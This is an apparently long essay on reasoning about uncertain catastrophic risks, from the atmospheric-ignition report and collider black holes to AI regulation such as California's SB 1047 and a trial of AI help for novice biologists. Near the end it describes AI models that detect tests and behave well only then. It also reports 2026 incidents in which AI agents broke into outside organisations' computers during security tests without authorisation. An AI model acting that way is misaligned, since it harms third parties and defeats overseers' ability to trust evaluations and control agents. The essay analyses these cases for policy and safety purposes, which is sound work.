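The report left open a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way, and called for more research because its argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Someone who demanded proof of safety could therefore have gone on objecting. But nobody had described what the "less simple" way was, while Teller had described a particular way in 1942 that the bomb could destroy the world, and the calculation showed that it would not work.

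The timing is more troubling, because the first test took place in July 1945, a year before the report. By then physicists had done enough calculations to satisfy themselves, but outsiders had no written argument to check. Time reported that Hans Bethe, who had worked on the bomb, told a Senate committee soon after the war that igniting the air or sea seemed "extremely unlikely".

Before testing the atomic bomb, Manhattan Project physicists investigated whether it could ignite the atmosphere and found strong reasons to think it couldn't. People still tell the story as one of recklessness. In 2026 Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, feared that competition between countries would lead AI developers to take excessive risks, and unfairly compared them to Manhattan Project scientists who thought they might ignite the atmosphere but tested the bomb anyway.

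### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, its designers predicted an explosion of 6 megatons, with a likely range of 4 to 8. The actual explosion was 15 megatons. Fallout landed on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

The usual explanation is the bomb's lithium. About 40% of it was lithium-6, which the designers knew would produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. They supposedly assumed that the rest, lithium-7, would do almost nothing, but the explosion's fast neutrons turned it into tritium too. Many histories include this explanation, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* also attributes the result to the lithium fuel.

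Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, say that lithium-7 does not explain why the Castle Bravo explosion was so much larger than predicted. The explanation was plausible because physicists knew little about lithium-7 before the test, and the known figure for its tritium production rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. But when researchers at Los Alamos simulated the explosion with modern programs, lithium-7 added little to it, and a colleague at Livermore, the other main American weapons laboratory, got similar results with different programs. The paper doesn't include these simulations, so outsiders can't check them. Bates and Chadwick suspect an error elsewhere, perhaps in how the designers expected materials to behave under extreme heat and pressure, but they say nobody may ever fully understand what went wrong.

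Whatever the cause, the true figure was almost twice the top of the designers' range. A range like theirs can allow for known uncertainties, such as a measurement that might be 20% too low, but not easily for a mistake in the method.

The month after Bravo, in the same series of tests, a Livermore bomb called Koon exploded with about a tenth of its predicted force. Someone who had learned from Bravo only that these calculations were unreliable could not have said whether the next bomb would be stronger or weaker than predicted.

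Bravo gives little reason to doubt the ignition report, even though both relied on calculations about extreme conditions that nobody could easily reproduce. Bravo's designers needed an accurate best estimate, whereas Konopinski and his colleagues only had to show that one quantity was larger than another. If they had been wrong about the heating by a factor of two and a half, as Bravo's designers were about the yield, the first atomic bomb would still have been tens of millions of times too weak for ignition.

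### The collider and the stars

In 2008 CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, was about to switch on the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. Critics feared that it would create a microscopic black hole, which would sink into the Earth and slowly swallow it. According to some theories in which space has extra dimensions, the collider could make black holes. Physicists expected any such hole to vanish within about 10⁻²⁷ seconds, because Stephen Hawking had shown in the 1970s that black holes should evaporate, but nobody had ever seen one evaporate.

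Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, therefore asked what would happen if Hawking was wrong. They began with a reassurance that physicists had often given. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have always struck the Earth, some in collisions with more than seven times the collider's energy. If such collisions could destroy a planet, the Earth should no longer exist.

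They found a weakness in this argument. A cosmic ray hits an atom that is almost at rest, so whatever the collision creates keeps moving at nearly the speed of light and might pass straight through the Earth. The collider smashes two beams together head-on, so some of what it creates could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold. An electrically charged black hole from a cosmic ray would still stop inside the Earth, but an uncharged one might not.

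Giddings and Mangano turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, the collapsed remains of ordinary stars. These are dense enough to stop even an uncharged black hole, and astronomers have observed some that are at least a billion years old. How fast a black hole grows depends on the distance below which the extra dimensions make gravity stronger:

- If this distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would not grow significantly before the Sun died.
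- If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed the dense stars that astronomers can see.

Every possible distance meets at least one of these conditions. Where Giddings and Mangano were unsure, they chose the assumption least favourable to their conclusion, such as the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in a star. Only a large error could therefore change their conclusion.

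This argument from missing evidence is a good one because dangerous black holes would very probably have left a sign by destroying the stars. It also largely avoids the anthropic shadow, because people could survive the loss of a distant white dwarf. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The collider has been smashing protons together since 2009, and physicists have found no black holes in its collisions.

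### The chance that the argument is wrong

Physicists did not publish a probability for a black-hole disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. That figure might be right if everything in the argument is correct. But even if physicists made a serious mistake in only one argument in a billion, the chance of a mistake in this one would be far greater than 10⁻⁴⁰.

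Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turn this into a formula. With X for the disaster and A for "the safety argument is sound":

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only the first of these numbers, the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, the chance that the argument is flawed is one in a thousand, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The first half of the formula comes to just under one in a billion. The second is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, so the total is about one in a million. This is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

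A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all were scrutinized as closely as those in the leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The mistake may be in the calculation, as when NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 because one team had used imperial units and another metric. It may be in the theory, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was only 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it. Or it may be in the model that applies the theory to a particular case, which Ord and colleagues illustrate with the lithium error in the Castle Bravo nuclear test.

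The last number in the example, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Total chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea how likely the collider would be to cause a disaster if the argument for its safety were flawed. They calculate that if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and only one such argument in 10,000 is flawed, this chance would have to be below 0.15%. They say it would be too bold to assume this without a substantial argument, and that the collider needed further analysis.

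They were right to ask for an argument, but not knowing the number is no reason to think it is above 0.15%. A physicist's mistake about white dwarfs doesn't make black holes any more dangerous. For a disaster to happen, the extra dimensions would have to exist and have a suitable size, the collider would have to make black holes, and Hawking would have to be wrong. The holes would then have to move slowly enough to stay in the Earth, and they would have to grow quickly. An engineer who finds a mistake in the calculations for a heavily loaded bridge has more reason to worry, because a bridge without enough steel may well fall down. When a safety argument fails, how likely we should think a disaster is depends on what we had reason to believe without that argument.

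A flaw in the safety case for an earlier collider turned out to be harmless. In 2005, when the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that its safety case had overlooked the anthropic shadow, the bias that arises because people can only observe a past that they survived. After correcting for this, they still put the risk from such accelerators below one in a trillion per year.

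Ord and colleagues argue that if a report puts a risk at one in a billion, allowing for error raises the estimate. A flaw in the report could also mean that the true risk is lower, but almost all other probabilities are higher than one in a billion. The same reasoning lowers very confident predictions of disaster. Suppose an argument puts the probability of disaster at 99% but has a 20% chance of being flawed. If the disaster would be only 10% likely given a flaw, the overall probability is about 81%.

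The best remedy is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. Two independent arguments, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, would both fail only one time in a million. Before turning to evidence from stars, Giddings and Mangano gave a backup argument that is strongest if Hawking's is wrong. Black holes evaporate and lose their charge through similar quantum processes, so if they can't evaporate, most would probably keep their charge. Those made by cosmic rays would then have stopped inside the Earth, and they have done no damage.

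### Pascal's mugging

If a small chance of error can justify taking a disaster seriously, it may seem to justify taking any imagined disaster seriously. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They answer that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel out.

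Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) describes a harder case. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill an unimaginably large number of people if he doesn't get it. He is almost certainly lying, but suppose there is a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance that he isn't, and he threatens 10²⁰⁰ people. The expected number of deaths from refusing is then 10¹⁰⁰, so paying the five dollars seems worthwhile. The threshold rule doesn't help, because the stranger can push the threshold as close to zero as he likes by threatening more people.

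Making the prior smaller doesn't help much, because the person making the threat can enlarge it vastly by adding a few symbols, which complicate the story only slightly. Yudkowsky uses a notation in which 3^^3 means 3 to the power of 27, about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 means a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high. The number in the threat, 3^^^^3, is far larger.

Some of Yudkowsky's commenters replied that refusing to pay the mugger might save people just as easily as kill them. Others answered that people carry out their threats slightly more often than they do the opposite. The first reply works only if the two possibilities cancel exactly, because with so many people threatened, even a minute difference in probability is enough to favor paying.

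A different solution is to put a limit on how bad any outcome can be, as Nordhaus did in reply to the dismal theorem. Tyler Cowen and the economist Jack High discussed such limits in 1988 in connection with an older puzzle about infinite winnings. With such a limit, the mugger eventually gains nothing by threatening more people. But the limit has to be so low that a tiny probability of reaching it doesn't matter, and near a low limit, killing another billion people would count for almost nothing.

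People could ignore any probability below some cutoff. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* defends a version of this but admits that the choice of cutoff is partly arbitrary. People can also abuse a cutoff by dividing up a risk. If a government ignores anything below one in a million, and 10,000 factories each have a one-in-two-million chance of causing a catastrophe, it will ignore every factory, although together they carry a risk of about one in 200.

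Robin Hanson, an economist who commented on Yudkowsky's essay, suggested instead that the number of people a stranger claims he can hurt has little to do with the number who will be hurt. If the chance that he is telling the truth falls at least as fast as his number rises, he gains nothing by naming a bigger one. People normally treat boasts this way, but someone who discounts large numbers too steeply might dismiss even good evidence that an action could affect billions of people.

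Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 that people should not take estimates of expected value literally when little evidence supports them, but should combine them with what they already believed. Suppose past experience suggests a harm of about zero, give or take 1 unit, and someone claims a harm of 10 units with a margin of error of 10. If both follow bell curves, the best estimate is 10 ÷ (1 + 10²), or about 0.1 units. A claim of 100 units with a margin of 100 gives only about 0.01, so the larger, less certain claim raises the estimate less. This seems the most useful of these answers in practice. But it assumes a prior with thin tails, and Weitzman argued that for some disasters nobody can be sure of that.

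Each of these rules has some strange results. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have proved that any theory of how to value gambles must do at least one of three things: sometimes favor giving up a sure benefit, however large, for a tiny chance of something far better; sometimes favor refusing an enormous possible gain to avoid a tiny extra risk; or allow A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

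People who dismiss a warning as a Pascal's mugging often overlook the size of the probability. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* says that the term requires both vast stakes and a tiny probability, and that people sometimes wrongly use it wherever the stakes are high. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies on behalf of those who fear AI that the probabilities they claim are very far from tiny. This shows that their argument differs in form from the mugger's, but not that the probabilities are right, since a mugger could also claim that his threat was 10% likely to be real.

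## How the argument is used in AI policy

In 2024 California's legislators considered regulating a danger that nobody had observed and whose size experts disputed. Their bill, SB 1047, would have applied to AI models that cost at least $100 million to train. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024), it would have required developers to publish how they would prevent large-scale harms and when they would shut a model down. It would also have made developers liable for catastrophes and created a state board to oversee their work.

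The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig supported the bill. In their 2024 *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, they called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that it did not require anyone to get a licence.

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the House of Representatives, asked the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, to put it aside for further study. She wrote in a letter of 7 August that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She added that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass-casualty harm from advanced models, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation.

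Her source for the lack of evidence was a paper by Sayash Kapoor and others about AI models that anyone can download. Kapoor and his colleagues had concluded that there was too little research to say how much these models added to existing risks. So Lofgren's statement was true, but at least partly because few people had studied the question.

Later that month Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in Congress made a similar case to Governor Gavin Newsom. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) then told the speaker of the state assembly that there was "a lack of evidentiary basis for establishing such a restrictive law". Some of their objections would hold even if the danger were real. The bill relied on safety tests that did not exist yet, so a company could not know how to comply. A California law would not stop someone in another state from releasing a dangerous model online. They thought the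 federal government could do more by controlling the physical tools that people need to make weapons.

But they also described AI safety as "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge". This means that developers do not know how to make their models safe, which is a reason to doubt the bill would work but hardly a reason to doubt the danger.

The industry group NetChoice called the harms "entirely theoretical" in its *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), on the grounds that nobody had yet misused an AI model to cause mass casualties. Nobody had, but supporters of the bill were mostly worried about models that companies had not built yet. Suppose someone thought there was a 10% chance that those future models would make such attacks much easier, and that even if so, there was only a 2% chance of an attack with an earlier model by August 2024. Seeing no attack would then lower the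 10% to about 9.8%.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, but he did not dismiss the danger as unproven. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. He wanted a law based on "empirical evidence and science" and on an analysis of how AI capabilities were developing.

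In a statement on the California State Senate website, Wiener complained that Newsom had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He also rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis. Lofgren welcomed the veto and said that any framework for AI risk "should be based on empirical data" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). Researchers cannot collect data on a catastrophe that has not happened, but they can collect data on what would make one possible, such as whether AI helps untrained people with the laboratory work needed to make a virus.

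### A high standard of evidence

Five days before the veto, 17 researchers published a short statement, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that if governments pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet a high standard. They warned that a major law might do more harm than good if legislators did not clearly understand the risks it addressed.

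They did not conclude that AI was safe. They expected much more powerful and riskier models to emerge soon, and wanted more research, more disclosure by developers and an early warning system. They also asked researchers to measure *marginal risk*, the danger that AI adds to what people could already do with older technology. For example, if a terrorist could find the same instructions with a search engine, an AI model that provides them adds little danger. This is a sensible way to measure risk, but people may treat a marginal risk that nobody has measured as zero, which is another argument from ignorance.

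The most useful proposal was a plan to match possible findings to responses in advance. For instance, a government might decide that if tests show a model greatly helps beginners make a virus, its developer must add certain safeguards before releasing it. People who disagree about whether this will happen can still agree on what to do if it does. The plan would work only if someone ran good tests and published the results early enough for the government to respond.

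Bommasani and colleagues did not say how high the standard of evidence should be, or which policies are highly committal. The standard should depend on how serious each kind of mistake would be, as in Rudner's examples of drugs and belt buckles. A high standard makes sense for a ban on training larger models, because the ban would be very expensive if the danger turned out to be imaginary. There is much less reason to apply one to a law that requires companies to report accidents.

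### Why the evidence is incomplete

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) agrees that good policy needs evidence, but argues that governments can make evidence harder to obtain by demanding too much of it before they act.

One reason is that companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published which decisions had caused it, so other researchers could not learn from them. AI companies used to publish the methods behind their best models but have become more secretive since about 2020.

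Some harms are much easier to study than others. Researchers can easily check whether a model makes openly racist statements, and developers can train it not to. Subtler prejudice, such as in the words a model associates with different groups, is harder to detect and often remains after training has removed the open statements. Most AI researchers also come from a few countries and may not think to look for problems that matter elsewhere, such as caste prejudice in India. A government that acts only on existing evidence will therefore neglect harms that researchers find hard to measure or do not notice.

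Casper and colleagues also point out that technology companies employ or fund many of the people who study AI. They say that five of the 17 researchers who called for evidence-based policy had ties to companies that regulation might affect, and that the researchers' article did not disclose those ties. Readers should have been told about the ties, but having them does not make the proposal wrong.

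They mostly describe biases that make AI look safer than it is, but other biases make it look more dangerous. A researcher who finds a model plotting against its developer can expect more attention than one who finds nothing, and a company may want people to think its product is powerful enough to be dangerous. Tests that are easy to run can also exaggerate a danger, as later happened with AI and laboratory work.

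### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. *Substantive regulation* limits what developers may do with their AI systems, and *process regulation* limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, though not necessarily a decisive one. But they say ignorance is a reason to adopt process regulation now, because these rules help people find out what they don't know.

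Suppose, for example, that a certain danger from AI has a 5% chance of being real. Restricting AI would cost £10 billion and, if the danger is real, would prevent £100 billion of harm. The restriction would prevent an expected £5 billion of harm, so it is not worth its cost.

Now suppose that the government could instead require companies to report on the danger, at a cost of £100 million, and that the reports would have a 50% chance of revealing a real danger in time. There is then a 2.5% chance that the government will discover a real danger and gain £90 billion by restricting AI, so the reports are worth £2.25 billion on average. That is far more than they cost, even though the restriction itself is not yet worthwhile. If the reports also had a 10% chance of causing a false alarm when there was no danger, they would still be worth about £1.3 billion, but they would be worth nothing if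 the government ignored them.

Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for such rules. Governments could require companies to register their most advanced models, assess the risks, let outsiders check the assessments and report serious incidents. Governments could also protect employees who report violations. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully achieved nine of the 15 goals. The United States had fully achieved only one, which was having a government institute that studies AI risks.

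Without documentation requirements, companies have a reason not to write down what they know. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns engineers against describing a possible defect in an email, because a lawyer could later use the email against the company. If every developer had to document its risks, and courts could compare the documents, a company that had avoided looking for problems would appear careless.

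One objection is that 15 sets of rules would be a lot of work for developers. Casper and colleagues reply that process rules are usually much less burdensome than substantive ones, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most demanding things on the list. This is a good answer for large companies, but it also means the rules would change less than they appear to. They would mainly affect companies that had made no promises or were tempted to break them. An outside assessment could still be expensive for a small developer, which is one reason to limit the rules to the most costly models.

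Newsom had criticised that kind of limit because cost is a poor guide to danger. Casper and colleagues agree, but they say that misjudging a model's danger matters less for process rules. A government that uses cost to decide which models to ban may ban a harmless one, but if it uses cost to decide which models companies must register, the worst result is usually some unnecessary paperwork. The objection that a small model could be dangerous still applies, because the government might not hear about that model.

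Critics also worry that reports will lead to stricter regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the reports persuaded people it was necessary, and that a democracy should not be protected from information. They are right in principle, but people can misread reports. A company that searches carefully for problems will report more of them than one that doesn't, so it may look more dangerous when it is safer.

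The line between the two kinds of rule is not always clear either. A requirement to assess a model's risks is a process rule, but a requirement to pass the assessment before releasing the model would stop some releases. SB 1047 included both kinds. Lofgren and Eshoo opposed the bill as a whole, but they supported its whistleblower protections and said its public reporting requirements would reveal more about the "true risks" of AI.

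### The California report and the laws that followed

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that he was working with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others on a scientific analysis of advanced AI and its risks (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024). Li was one of the 17 researchers who had asked for a high standard of evidence, and Rishi Bommasani, the first author of their article, became a lead writer of the analysis.

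In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) count historical comparisons, simulations and tests in which people try to make a model misbehave as empirical evidence, along with harms that have already happened. They point out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage.

The example shows that there can be evidence of a danger before it has harmed anyone. But physicists can predict a nuclear explosion because they have a well-tested theory of how one works, and nobody has a comparable theory of what a future AI model will do. The early internet, which the report also discusses, may be a better comparison. Researchers had warned about weak security since the 1970s, but the designers had built the network for a small group of people who trusted one another. By 1988, when a student's program spread out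 of control and disabled 5% to 10% of the connected computers, the network's basic design was hard to change.

The report also describes how the evidence changed in the nine months after the veto. OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of expert virologists on a test of laboratory knowledge. In May 2025 Anthropic added stronger safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Anthropic did not claim to have shown that the model could help someone make a weapon.

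Legislators did not always distinguish uncertain risks from unlikely or distant ones. A background paper for a California State Assembly hearing described the risks of the most advanced models as, for the moment, "speculative and remote", though possibly catastrophic. A risk is speculative if there is little evidence either way and remote if the harm is improbable or far off, so a speculative risk is not necessarily remote.

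The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio leads and about a hundred experts help to write, calls the general problem the "evidence dilemma". The dilemma appears in the first full edition (January 2025) and the second (February 2026). If governments act on limited evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for better evidence, AI may improve so suddenly that they have no time to prepare.

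Process regulation is a partial solution because it lets a government collect evidence while it waits. But policymakers may still have to choose between restricting AI and allowing a serious risk before the evidence is complete. Reports would not help much if a disaster was the first clear sign of the danger.

California tried this approach a year after the veto, when Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53. It requires large developers of advanced models to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and it bars them from punishing employees who raise concerns about such risks. The state can fine a company that breaks these rules or its own published plan. The law does not include SB 1047's liability for catastrophes. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. In the European Union,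 developers of the most capable models have had to assess risks and report serious incidents since August 2025.

These are mostly process rules. People who had disagreed about whether there was enough evidence to regulate AI could accept them without settling the question. It will take longer to find out whether the reports contain useful information and whether governments act on it.

### A trial that found no significant difference

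Much of the argument over SB 1047 was about whether AI would help people make biological weapons. A model's high score on a virology test does not settle this, because a user may fail to get the right answers out of the model, or may get them and still be unable to do the laboratory work. The best way to find out is to give some beginners access to AI and see whether they do better at laboratory work than beginners without it.

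*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they tried to complete tasks like those involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus of a kind that doctors use in gene therapy, all without being taught how. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with some safety filters switched off.

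Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three tasks. A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

A politician could truthfully say that the largest trial so far found no evidence that AI helped beginners complete the work. How much this shows depends on how likely the trial was to detect an effect. Because so few people in either group succeeded, Hong and colleagues estimated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Even if AI had tripled the odds, the trial would have had a 27% chance of missing the effect.

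The result is still evidence against AI doubling the odds of success, though it is far from showing that AI does not help. The chance that exactly four of the nine successful people would come from the AI group was about 25% if AI made no difference and about 10% if it doubled the odds. Someone who had thought these two possibilities equally likely should therefore lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to about 29%.

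The trial was much better at ruling out very large effects. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that about 19% of people would succeed without AI and 40% with it. If 40% had succeeded with AI, about 31 people in that group would have finished, instead of four. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 12% and 27%, also far too high. People who had inferred from test scores that AI would soon let most beginners do this work were wrong about the models of mid-2025.

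After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks. They estimated that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might also have made people about a quarter less likely to succeed. The estimate is uncertain, but it suggests some benefit. In growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. People with AI were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

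The participants' experience suggests why the benefit was not larger. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and beginners could not tell that they were wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

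Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case, because a real attacker might have more training or time and would be able to use newer models. The trial may also overstate what an attacker could do, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and made some of the work easier than it would be in practice. The trial can't show how much a 1.4-fold increase matters, because that depends on how many people would try to make a weapon and what the successful ones would do with it.

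Someone who says in late 2026 that this trial found AI to be harmless is treating a weak test as a strong one and applying its result to models that did not exist when the researchers ran it. The trial did not prove the danger either, since its main result showed no benefit and the more positive estimates are compatible with no benefit. We would learn more by repeating the trial with newer models and more people than by arguing about what the first one implies.

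### "No one understands how these models work"

Trials show what people can do with a model but not how it works, which even its developers largely can't explain. Engineers write only the training program, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model gives good answers. Researchers can explain only a small part of what those numbers do.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treat not knowing as a reason for alarm. They say that companies grow AI systems instead of designing them, so nobody can choose a system's goals. Training rewards behaviour, and can produce goals quite different from those the trainers intended. Natural selection, for example, favoured people who ate energy-rich food, and people evolved a taste for sweetness as a result. They later invented sweeteners with almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI much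 more intelligent than people to have strange goals of this kind, and to kill everyone while pursuing them.

A sceptic can use the same ignorance against Yudkowsky and Soares. If nobody understands how today's models work, nobody can be sure that a future one will have lasting goals, or that those goals will conflict with human survival. On this view, they claim to know far more about how an unbuilt machine would work than anyone knows about existing ones.

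The first argument shows that developers cannot assure us that a much more capable model would be safe, because they can't check what it is trying to do. The second is a good reason not to be nearly certain of disaster, but the sceptic is wrong to conclude from it that disaster is improbable. Ignorance alone wouldn't show that disaster is likely either, but Yudkowsky and Soares also use a comparison with natural selection to try to predict what training will produce. Their case depends on how good that comparison is, and on their further claims about what a superhuman AI could do.

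Suppose an engineer inspects an old footbridge and finds that nobody kept the drawings or recorded what it is made of. She can't certify that it is safe, and the council may have a rule that closes any bridge without a certificate. But to show that the bridge is dangerous, she would need other evidence, such as cracks in a beam or a record of collapses among bridges by the same builder. The council would be overstating her findings if it told people that the bridge was about to collapse. But keeping the bridge open because she hasn't proved that it will fall would repeat NASA's reasoning on the night before the Challenger launch.

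Not understanding a model also makes good test results less reassuring. The California report says that models can often detect when they are being tested. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model would misbehave in real use and, if it would, an 80% chance that it would detect the test and behave well. Passing the test then lowers the chance of misbehaviour in real use only to about 17%.

### A policy for uncertainty

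In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world about as much as electricity or the internet did, and that this will take decades because businesses and institutions adopt new tools slowly even when the tools improve quickly. They also doubt that people need to understand a system fully to control it. A company can limit what an AI system has access to, monitor what it does and switch it off if something goes wrong, as companies already do with other machines and with their staff.

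Narayanan and Kapoor make a forecast, give reasons for it, and accept that other people will disagree, so theirs is not an argument from ignorance. They look for policies that would help even if their forecast is wrong, an approach they call *resilience*. They contrast it with *nonproliferation*, which means limiting who can build or obtain powerful models. To build resilience, governments can pay for research on risks, collect reports of accidents, protect whistleblowers and improve the security of important computer systems. They can also strengthen defences that do not depend on controlling AI. For example, a model asked to write a friendly business email has no way to detect that the sender is a fraudster, but an email filter may detect the fraud from other clues.

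There is a good argument against relying on nonproliferation. If only two or three companies may build powerful models, everyone depends on those companies not to make a mistake, and fewer outsiders can study the models or use them for defence. If other people obtain a model anyway, a country that relied on keeping it secret would be poorly prepared. A government that restricts AI out of uncertainty should weigh these dangers too, as Sunstein argued about precautions in general.

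Resilience works best when harm begins on a small scale and people have time to learn from it. Banks, for example, can study one year's fraud and improve their defences before the next. Resilience works less well if the first serious failure is a catastrophe, or if AI improves faster than institutions can respond. The policy therefore depends more on the forecast of slow change than it first appears to. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that better monitoring would reveal whether the forecast was failing. That would help if governments had decided beforehand how they would respond, as Bommasani and his colleagues proposed in 2024.

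### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had broken into the computers of outside organisations during cybersecurity tests, without authorisation to attack those targets. One of these organisations, the AI model hosting company Hugging Face, had announced the break-in before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely cause.

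Until these incidents, a critic could correctly say that no AI agent was known to have escaped a developer's controls and harmed an outsider. The incidents also show that the limits developers set on their agents can fail, and that a developer may not notice immediately. This is a problem for anyone who relies on monitoring to keep AI under control, and a reason to improve the monitoring. The earlier lack of reported incidents may not have been evidence of safety, because smaller ones could have gone unnoticed.

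But the agents were taking part in hacking tests. Their developers had told them to attack something, and in some cases had set up the tests badly. Attacks on the wrong computer in these conditions do not show that an agent would attack anyone while doing ordinary office work, that it has lasting goals of its own, or that people could not stop a more capable agent. NetChoice's statement about mass casualties also remains true.

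Suppose incidents like these had a 90% chance of happening by now if AI agents are going to become very hard to control, and a 45% chance if they are not, because people make mistakes when setting up tests. The likelihood ratio is 2, so someone who had estimated the danger at 10% should raise that estimate to about 18%. Someone who thought such incidents were almost impossible with controllable agents should raise it much more.

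Knowing how often this happens would also help. Two or three break-ins in a thousand similar tests would be more worrying than the same number in ten million. The public cannot estimate the rate from a list of incidents alone. Developers would need to report how many tests they ran, what the agents could reach and how carefully anyone checked afterwards.
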